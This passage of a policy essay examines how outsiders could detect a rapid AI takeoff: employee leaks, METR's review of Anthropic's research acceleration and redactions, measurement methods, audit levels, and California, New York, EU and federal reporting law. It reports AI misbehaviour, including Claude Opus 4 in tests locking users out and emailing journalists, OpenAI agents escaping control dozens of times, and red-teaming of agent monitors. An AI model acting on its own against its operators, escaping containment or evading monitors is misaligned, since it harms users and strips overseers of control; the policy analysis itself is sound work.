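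Specific facts more often reach the public through anonymous sources who talk to journalists. In The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a dozen employees at several companies described encrypted chats and private dinners about AI risk. Two people who had attended an OpenAI staff meeting also revealed, within a week, that Sam Altman was willing to slow down alongside rivals. Staff meetings are easy to leak, though, because so many people attend that the company would struggle to find the source. The company could find the source more easily if someone leaked a graph that only thirty people had seen.

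### Would it work in a takeoff?

To reveal a hard takeoff, an employee has to know the facts, understand what they mean, believe that outsiders should hear them, and act within weeks. Most employees could fail to take one of these steps for reasons other than cowardice.

Suppose 200 people can see the relevant results. Half of them recognise a takeoff, a quarter of those think outsiders should know, and a tenth of those speak up within six weeks. That is 2.5 people on average. If AI has taken over most of the research and only 20 people can see the results, the average falls to 0.25. The fractions are guesses, but any others would give the same tenfold drop, as long as the remaining staff were no more willing to talk.

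Employees might be less willing to speak up during a takeoff. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly. Anyone who believes this has a reason to keep quiet, since exposure might let a company they trust less take the lead. The people most inclined to warn the public are also leaving. Coxon, Chughtai and Engels can speak more freely now, but they no longer see what their former employers' newest models can do.

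Official channels are also slow. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly reports to directors, but a month is a long time in a hard takeoff. An employee could go straight to the Attorney General instead, but LawAI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene if the company has broken no law. Even under the pending federal bill, an employee who had lost their job could have to wait 180 days for the Labor Department before going to court, and a hard takeoff could be over by then.

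Employees who think a takeoff may kill everyone they know would also have less reason to worry about losing their shares or being sued. It would be rash to assume that all twenty would stay silent, and one person with documents would be enough to alert outsiders. The most likely result is probably that a few officials learn something specific while the public hears only that another alarmed employee has resigned.

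Field proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, run regular anonymised interviews with researchers at the leading companies. This looks more promising than waiting for an employee to come forward. A researcher who would never call a hotline might answer a direct question, and a company would struggle to trace a change in many people's answers to one employee.

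### Should the AI report it?

The AI systems doing the research would also know about a takeoff, and they have no shares to lose. Executives might not attempt serious wrongdoing if they knew that their AI would report it.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in tests, Claude Opus 4 frequently locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement when it was shown serious wrongdoing and its instructions encouraged it to act boldly. Anthropic presented this as a cause for concern. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, Anthropic asked Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now because Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

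False reports would be common because people use AI so much. If models held a billion conversations a day and wrongly reported one in ten million, they would accuse a hundred innocent people daily. Anyone could also provoke a false report by showing forged documents to a model. And an AI that leaks company secrets whenever it thinks this is justified is hard to distinguish from one that has escaped control, which is one of the things a whistleblower would be trying to prevent.

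A more modest rule would avoid most of these problems. The AI would refuse to help conceal a takeoff and would answer truthfully when an authorised outsider asked about its work, but it would not contact anyone on its own initiative. For now that seems the better rule, though it depends on the company letting outsiders question the AI and on nobody having trained it to lie.

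## What do outsiders find when a company lets them in?

The most thorough outside review of a frontier developer so far, by the nonprofit METR, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. METR published that conclusion but could not publish most of the evidence for it, so nearly everyone outside the company has to trust METR's judgment.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

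METR worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published its findings a week later. Anthropic had invited METR. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

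METR wanted to know whether capability was growing faster inside the company, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to hold it back. According to METR's summary of the data, quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, and historical data on how efficient its algorithms had become. METR also saw headcounts, staff surveys, counts of merged code, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that agents had done on their own. It interviewed about 15 key employees. It also met often with the two Anthropic researchers it thought knew most about measuring acceleration, who spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for it.

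The interviews' scope was wide and set in advance, but it excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. METR also relied on the company's staff for its data. An assessor in that position can notice inconsistent numbers but would struggle to discover a project that nobody mentioned.

### How METR measured the pace

The main measure in the public report is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score that combines many benchmarks. Epoch's index assumes that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

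expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise as models improve. When *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results at once. This makes it possible to compare an old model with a new one even if every benchmark is either too hard for the old one or too easy for the new one.

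The next step is to plot each model's capability against its date. The slope of the line is the pace of progress in points per year, and the acceleration factor is the slope after October 2025 divided by the slope before it. METR estimates a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which means Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on LessWrong (dprkay, 2026), gives the new slope as about 29 points a year, so the old one must have been about 15.

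The interval is wide because a year of progress includes only a handful of models. METR is even less certain in its overall judgement, and would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. A confidence interval accounts for scatter around the line, but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. Brinsa reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that progress was about twice as fast.

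The unreleased models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7, are evidence against a single jump at Mythos Preview. But dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. That slope is within METR's interval, but the forecasts differ. Another year at METR's pace would bring about 23 months of progress at the old rate. On dprkay's reading, the jump would not repeat and the year would bring fewer than 20 months. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and took them to be versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less new evidence than two separate models would.

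Infobae lists other weaknesses that METR acknowledges. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much better the models have become at real work. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 18 points a year instead of 15, the factor would fall to 1.6. But the factor could understate future progress if AI takes over more research tasks and growth speeds up again.

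### Is AI the cause?

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other causes contributed heavily in late 2025. Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in pace, and without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

This is more a judgement than a measurement, because nobody can run Anthropic for a year without AI and compare the results. METR ruled out one other explanation, that the computing power used for training had grown faster. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers, but METR saw some signs that AI working fully on its own would soon contribute more.

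A factor of 1.9 is far short of a hard takeoff. Whether it could grow into a takeoff depends on bottlenecks, and METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR was not confident about this, because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so outside experts can't check the part of the assessment that matters most for predicting a takeoff.

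### The public report and the private one

Anthropic's August risk report exists in two versions. In the public version, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (August 14, 2026).

METR read the private version, which was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

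METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

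Anthropic's public statement that research had not yet doubled in speed was defensible, because 1.97 is less than 2. But someone told only that might imagine a factor of 1.3 or 1.5, and would not know that the company thought it might have passed 2. The correction came 83 days after Benzinga's story. That delay did little harm at the present pace, but most of a hard takeoff would happen in that time.

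METR had also found that Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one in a staff survey. The survey was part of the evidence in the February report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion, but largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, and it judged the report's own evidence inadequate. In both reports, the problem METR found made AI's contribution to research look smaller than it did in the underlying data. Two cases don't prove a pattern, and METR found both problems using material that Anthropic gave it.

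The August report is 186 pages long and includes a good deal that Anthropic did not have to disclose. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", an assumption that only someone who has seen both versions of the report can test.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

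Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

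Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but thought them acceptable if there would have been no report without them. He noted that METR was allowed to publish only part of its case, and that the full case is presumably stronger. He wants Congress to see the rest, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Brinsa complains that the public was given the conclusion without the evidence for it.

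McCandlish's argument is strong for technical details, because a rival that learned which training method had produced the largest gain could copy it. The argument is weaker for overall figures, such as how much faster the company's algorithms had improved this year than last, because a rival couldn't build anything from them. Readers don't know how much of the missing material was of each kind.

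Redactions on this scale are unusual for METR. Earlier in 2026, it studied the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. Admitting that its agents misbehaved may embarrass a company, but it doesn't help competitors build better agents. The sources of faster research are among a company's most valuable secrets, and they become more valuable as research speeds up. Anthropic's reason for redacting would therefore be strongest during a takeoff.

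Still, Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely, and those are what the public would most need in a takeoff. If METR announced that a company was progressing ten times as fast as before, that would be alarming even without any graphs. The difficulty would come when the company or its supporters disputed the figure and nobody else could check it.

### Other ways to measure acceleration

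Unlike METR's index, which measures results, most of the other published figures measure the work that goes into research, so they can rise without progress getting any faster.

In September, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which it plans to update regularly. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work (AL3 or above).

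A share of the work is not a speed. If AI speeds up a share *s* of the research process by a factor *k*, and the rest continues as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To reach METR's 1.9, the other 74% would have to go about 1.4 times as fast, which is plausible given how much of it AI assists with. But Claude could also do the same 26% with almost no speed-up, if it took as long over its tasks as people had.

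Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The rise since February is more informative than the level, if the company used the same method both times. Todd extrapolates from that rise and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and to do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the last tasks to be automated may be much harder than the first.

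In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) concludes from this increase that, if each line is as good and as concise as the old code, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. He adds that others at METR disagree.

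The results of such a model depend heavily on its assumptions. In a simple version, output equals code to the power of one third, multiplied by everything else to the power of two thirds, and only the amount of code changes. Eight times as much code then doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If half of the new code is padding, the real increase is fourfold, and output rises to only about 1.6 times its original level.

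Claude's share of merged code is even less useful for detecting a takeoff. Tom's Hardware reported that it had passed 80% by June, and it can't go above 100% however fast research becomes. Tests of single skills, by contrast, can exaggerate how much research has sped up. In a recurring Anthropic test, each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. That is about a seventeenfold improvement on one well-defined task, while the company's overall pace roughly doubled.

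Staff surveys produce the highest numbers. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company. By the formula above, a twelvefold speed-up in half of the research process would make the whole process only 1.85 times as fast, so the polls and METR's estimate could both be about right.

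It is also unclear what people mean by such answers. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate by its staff that Mythos made them four times as productive. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, one straightforward interpretation is that AI helps as much as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay calls that much help very unlikely.

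People are poor judges of their own speed. In METR's first trial with software developers, in 2025, the participants believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks had taken 19% longer with it. A second trial began that August with 57 developers, who listed their tasks in advance and could use AI only on a random selection of them. But METR (2026) reported in February that AI had become so widely used that its effect on individual tasks was harder to measure. Developers who hate working without AI can decline to take part or leave some tasks off the list, and the omitted tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most.

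Companies also publish ratings of their models. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" for self-improvement if it helps each researcher about as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. A "Critical" model can fully automate AI research. Another sign of the Critical level is that OpenAI spends several months producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time each took in 2024. A rating like this is easy to understand, but a company could go from 1.5 to 4 times its old pace without the rating changing. A hard takeoff could also be nearly over before the speed-up had lasted long enough to count as Critical.

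Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems, but the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure, according to METR's evaluations of public models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Auditors who stay

METR published its assessment 85 days after starting work on it. If capability had been doubling every two weeks, it would have doubled six times in that time, and the conclusions about the company would have been out of date when they were published.

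An embedded auditor, meaning an outside evaluator with continuing access to a company's staff, data and unreleased models, could be much quicker. Such an auditor could watch the same figures every week and notice a change in slope within a month or so. Anthropic has promised to take in embedded evaluators as part of what it calls its commitment to pacing the frontier. McCandlish said METR's assessment was separate from this promise but showed why such evaluators were a good idea.

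The closest examples so far have been short visits. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises, published in March and October 2026, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. They found new vulnerabilities both times.

Those monitoring systems matter because no auditor could read everything the agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Each week, a monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for more automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reached a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People therefore saw about one transcript in every one to two million through this system. An embedded auditor would have to let AI do most of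 the reading, as Anthropic's own staff do, and would need a way to tell whether that AI could be trusted.

Embedded auditors also need permission to tell people outside the company if they spot a takeoff. The agreement would have to settle in advance which findings they can report, to whom, and how quickly.

### How sure can an auditor be?

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

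| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
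| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's work at Anthropic seems to fall between the first two levels. METR had much more access than outsiders usually get, but it studied one question and used data that Anthropic's staff had gathered.

An AAL-2 audit could work quite well for a company that was openly accelerating. A company trying to hide a takeoff would have to deceive its auditors, perhaps by keeping its best model off the list of things to examine, and only an AAL-4 audit could rule out such deception. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research to make the top two levels possible, and the leading companies to try early versions. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, so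 they have an interest in more audits. That makes their account of the limits more persuasive, since it amounts to admitting that auditors can't yet do the most important part of the job.

### What independence requires

Auditors paid by the company they examine have a reason to please it. METR avoids the most obvious form of this problem by relying on donations and accepting no payment for its assessments, though Boston 25 News notes that AI companies do give it free access to their models. In August, METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months. That is enough for one organisation to investigate a few companies, but donations may not pay for permanent teams at every frontier developer.

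If companies do pay their auditors, Brundage and colleagues want the auditors to disclose all financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a waiting period before anyone moves from an auditor to an AI company or back. AI companies pay very well for the skills METR's staff have, and an assessor who hopes to work at Anthropic may hesitate to embarrass it.

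Access can influence an auditor as much as money can. METR needed Anthropic's agreement to do its assessment, and Anthropic could refuse the next one if it disliked the result. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute first. METR still published an unwelcome finding about the August report, which is some evidence of its independence, but an organisation that works by invitation must always consider whether it will be invited back.

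METR controlled its published conclusions and could warn readers about redactions, but Anthropic decided what evidence readers saw, and no third party could settle a disagreement between them. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies and auditors may publish redacted summaries, but they want the full audit to go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public still would not be able to check the evidence, but regulators who received the full audit would.

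They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of listed American companies. It could take away an auditor's accreditation for poor work, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

METR also had no power to demand data. When Anthropic withheld something it considered too sensitive, METR could only tell readers so. A financial auditor who can't get essential records can refuse to approve a company's accounts, which is serious for a company that needs investors. An AI auditor's refusal would put similar pressure on a company only if customers, insurers or governments insisted on a completed audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments start by requiring audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence.

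For now, a company that expects an awkward finding can choose not to invite outside assessors. METR's assessment of acceleration covers only Anthropic, which invited the assessors in after saying publicly for months that AI was speeding up its research. The assessment would not reveal a takeoff at a company that had invited nobody.

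## What must companies tell governments by law?

No law in force in December 2026 clearly requires a company to tell a government that AI has sped up its research. The closest requirement is that large developers send California summaries of catastrophic risks from internal deployment, which they must also start sending to New York in 2027. These summaries are confidential, and a company could write an honest one without saying how fast its research is moving.

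*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this omission to product-safety law, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before using it, that the danger comes from customers, and that legal duties begin at the point of sale. A model that helps build its own successor doesn't fit these assumptions.

They find that this leaves three gaps. The laws don't make clear when they cover internal use. They require assessments at fixed times, but a company can retrain an internal model every day. Regulators also can't tell which internal models exist. A regulator must know what a company is running to show that the law applies, but may have no right to ask until it has shown this. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by keeping inspectors at the plants.

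| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of general-purpose models; the strictest duties start at 10^25 operations |
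| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Regular report on internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Within 30 days of each quarter's end, or on an agreed schedule | None |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
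| What the public sees | Safety frameworks, reports on released models, yearly anonymous totals | The same, with yearly totals from 2028 | Some summaries |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California

The California Legislature wrote SB 53 for anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All such developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

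- Someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The company loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

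Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. It could matter in a takeoff if the AI doing the research had begun to hide things from its makers. But the 15 days run from discovery, so a company that doesn't detect the deception doesn't have to report it.

The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of the definition. The state said the attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Although the models had escaped a closed environment, they did so during a test of hacking ability, and it would be hard to show that they had deceived OpenAI in the way the deception clause describes.

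Every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred, large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A company can choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office may show them only to staff with a specific need to know. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their risk assessments of internal models. Lawmakers replaced that requirement with the confidential summaries and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

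A company's own rules largely determine what goes into a summary. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. OpenAI's framework has a category for self-improvement, and Anthropic has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. These began as voluntary promises, but California can now fine a company for breaking them. However, a developer whose framework never mentioned research speed might not have to assess it.

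A company nearing its own threshold could also change the threshold, but it would then have to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. That publication would be one of the few clues to a takeoff that SB 53 would make public.

A software explosion could even produce some new models that SB 53 doesn't cover. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability tenfold, a model that once took 5 × 10^26 operations to train would take 5 × 10^25, and it would no longer count as a frontier model under the law. A company with plenty of chips would probably use them to train something stronger instead, but smaller and equally dangerous models could go unregulated by SB 53. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by January 1, 2027.

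### What an investigation found

California seems to have learned more by asking questions than from incident reports. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September after the Hugging Face attack and then subpoenaed the company, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

Bonta sued on November 16. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. The two figures may not count the same things, but the state says its number is higher than anything OpenAI has disclosed publicly. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively and that every major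 AI lab has found the same problem.

Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking California's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. These old, general laws gave the state more grounds to sue than the new AI law did. But Bonta knew to investigate because an attack on another company had already become public, and a takeoff with no victim would not give an attorney general that reason to investigate.

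California may widen its definition. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The state published its recommendations on November 18 (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*), but the Legislature would have to turn them into law. Even then, a rule about loss of control would not cover an AI that was doing what it was told, only much faster. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists recursive self-improvement among the problems California still has to address.

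### New York and Illinois from January 2027

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has to report anything under it yet.

The amended text in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines a critical safety incident almost word for word as California does, so it will miss the same events. But its deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours from when a company determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe so. The company therefore can't wait for the end of a long investigation. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Under a rule like New York's, it would have had three days if the breach had counted as an incident.

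New York also closes a loophole in California's law, which lets developers pick their own schedule for submitting summaries of internal risk. In New York, the regulator has to agree to the schedule. Current guidance sets a deadline of 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. These summaries were meant to be confidential too, but the clause that exempts them from records requests refers to the wrong section of the act. A journalist might use this error to request them, though New York's general protection for trade secrets would probably still block much of the request.

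Large developers must also register with New York State, name their main owners and provide three contacts. Kwon and Casper think this partly solves the problem of regulators not knowing whom to ask. Registration shows the state that a company exists and trains large models, but not which models it uses internally or what they can do.

The RAISE Act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A developer with a Manhattan office could try to keep a secret model outside the act by training it in Texas and giving access only to its San Francisco staff. SB 53 has no equivalent limit.

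The most promising clause for detecting a takeoff lets New York's regulator consider further reporting requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. The state might therefore be able to demand figures on research speed without passing another law, although a company could challenge such a rule in court. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill that would remove this uncertainty by requiring quarterly reports on AI-run research.

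Kwon and Casper criticised both states for having no independent way to check what companies tell them, since companies submit summaries without the underlying test results. Newer law has begun to fill this gap. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York has set up a $55 million centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI and help review companies' frameworks.

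In September California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that create a framework for independent AI audits and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. This should make audits more trustworthy where they happen. None of these measures obviously requires an auditor to measure how fast a company's research is going, and an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework could miss an acceleration that the framework doesn't mention.

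### The European Union

The EU requires notice earlier in a model's development than the American states do. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the notice could arrive before training ends. The Commission would then know that a large model was coming, but not how the model affected the company's research.

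Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a framework that describes its safety procedures in general terms. It also sends a Model Report, which describes a particular model's capabilities, test results and safeguards.

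A Model Report would be the most useful document in any of these laws for spotting a takeoff, but a company must send one when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for a purely internal model, regulators would mainly see the general framework.

The Code also requires reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A breach can count even if nobody is injured, so the Code might have covered some of the 2026 break-ins that fell below California's threshold. Faster research is not among the incidents that signatories must report.

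It is harder to tell whether the act covers a model that never reaches the market. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to models placed on the market, but Kwon and Casper describe how they could still apply to a model used only inside the company. The act treats an AI system as "put into service" when a company supplies it for its own use. According to Recital 97, part of the explanatory text at the start of the act, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system that it puts into service. A research agent with tools and access to the company's code would be such a system. The act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption doesn't extend to developing commercial models.

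A company would have two good replies. First, putting a system into service for one's own use means use within the EU, so a model available only to staff in San Francisco may fall outside the act. Second, Recital 97 says the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that aren't essential for supplying a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission could answer that a model that designs the company's next product is essential to supplying it. That seems a fair reading, but it is untested, and recitals only guide interpretation.

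The case for coverage is strongest if the internal model is a further-trained version of one already on sale. The Commission's guidelines treat later training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the Code requires a new Model Report when capabilities change materially. But the company decides what is material, and if it retrains a model every night, each change may look trivial even when three months of changes add up to a substantially different model.

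### Washington

A federal rule once covered unreleased models. In October 2023, President Biden signed an order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In early June 2026 Trump signed an order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. It relies on voluntary clearance of models before release (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Companies don't have to take part, and the process doesn't apply to a model that a company doesn't plan to release. The later White House agreement with the major AI companies isn't binding either.

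Members of Congress have proposed legislation, but none has become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in the same week as the June order. The older Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights. Kwon and Casper think this could cover internal models. But the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when the developer makes a model available to others, and the department would have to know which company to ask.

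The federal government could also weaken the state laws. A presidential order of December 11, 2025 tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. SB 53 remains in force. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so overriding one (pre-emption) takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

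Both states can let companies follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict, though New York would still get a copy of every report. Khan worries that Congress will override the states before federal officials have working tests, so that the state duties would end before the federal ones had any effect. This seems most likely for recursive self-improvement, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

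For now, the federal government's strongest tool is the power to demand answers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. A company that ignores such a demand can be taken to court. But companies have to provide only what the FTC requests, and a request about incidents might not cover a graph of research speed.

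### Securities law

A listed company in the United States must disclose a lot to investors, and the public can read these disclosures. Its quarterly reports must discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to materially affect the business. The largest companies must file these reports within 40 days of the end of the quarter. Companies must report some events separately within four business days, including major deals, the departure of top executives and serious cyberattacks on the company, but an AI breakthrough is not one of the listed events.

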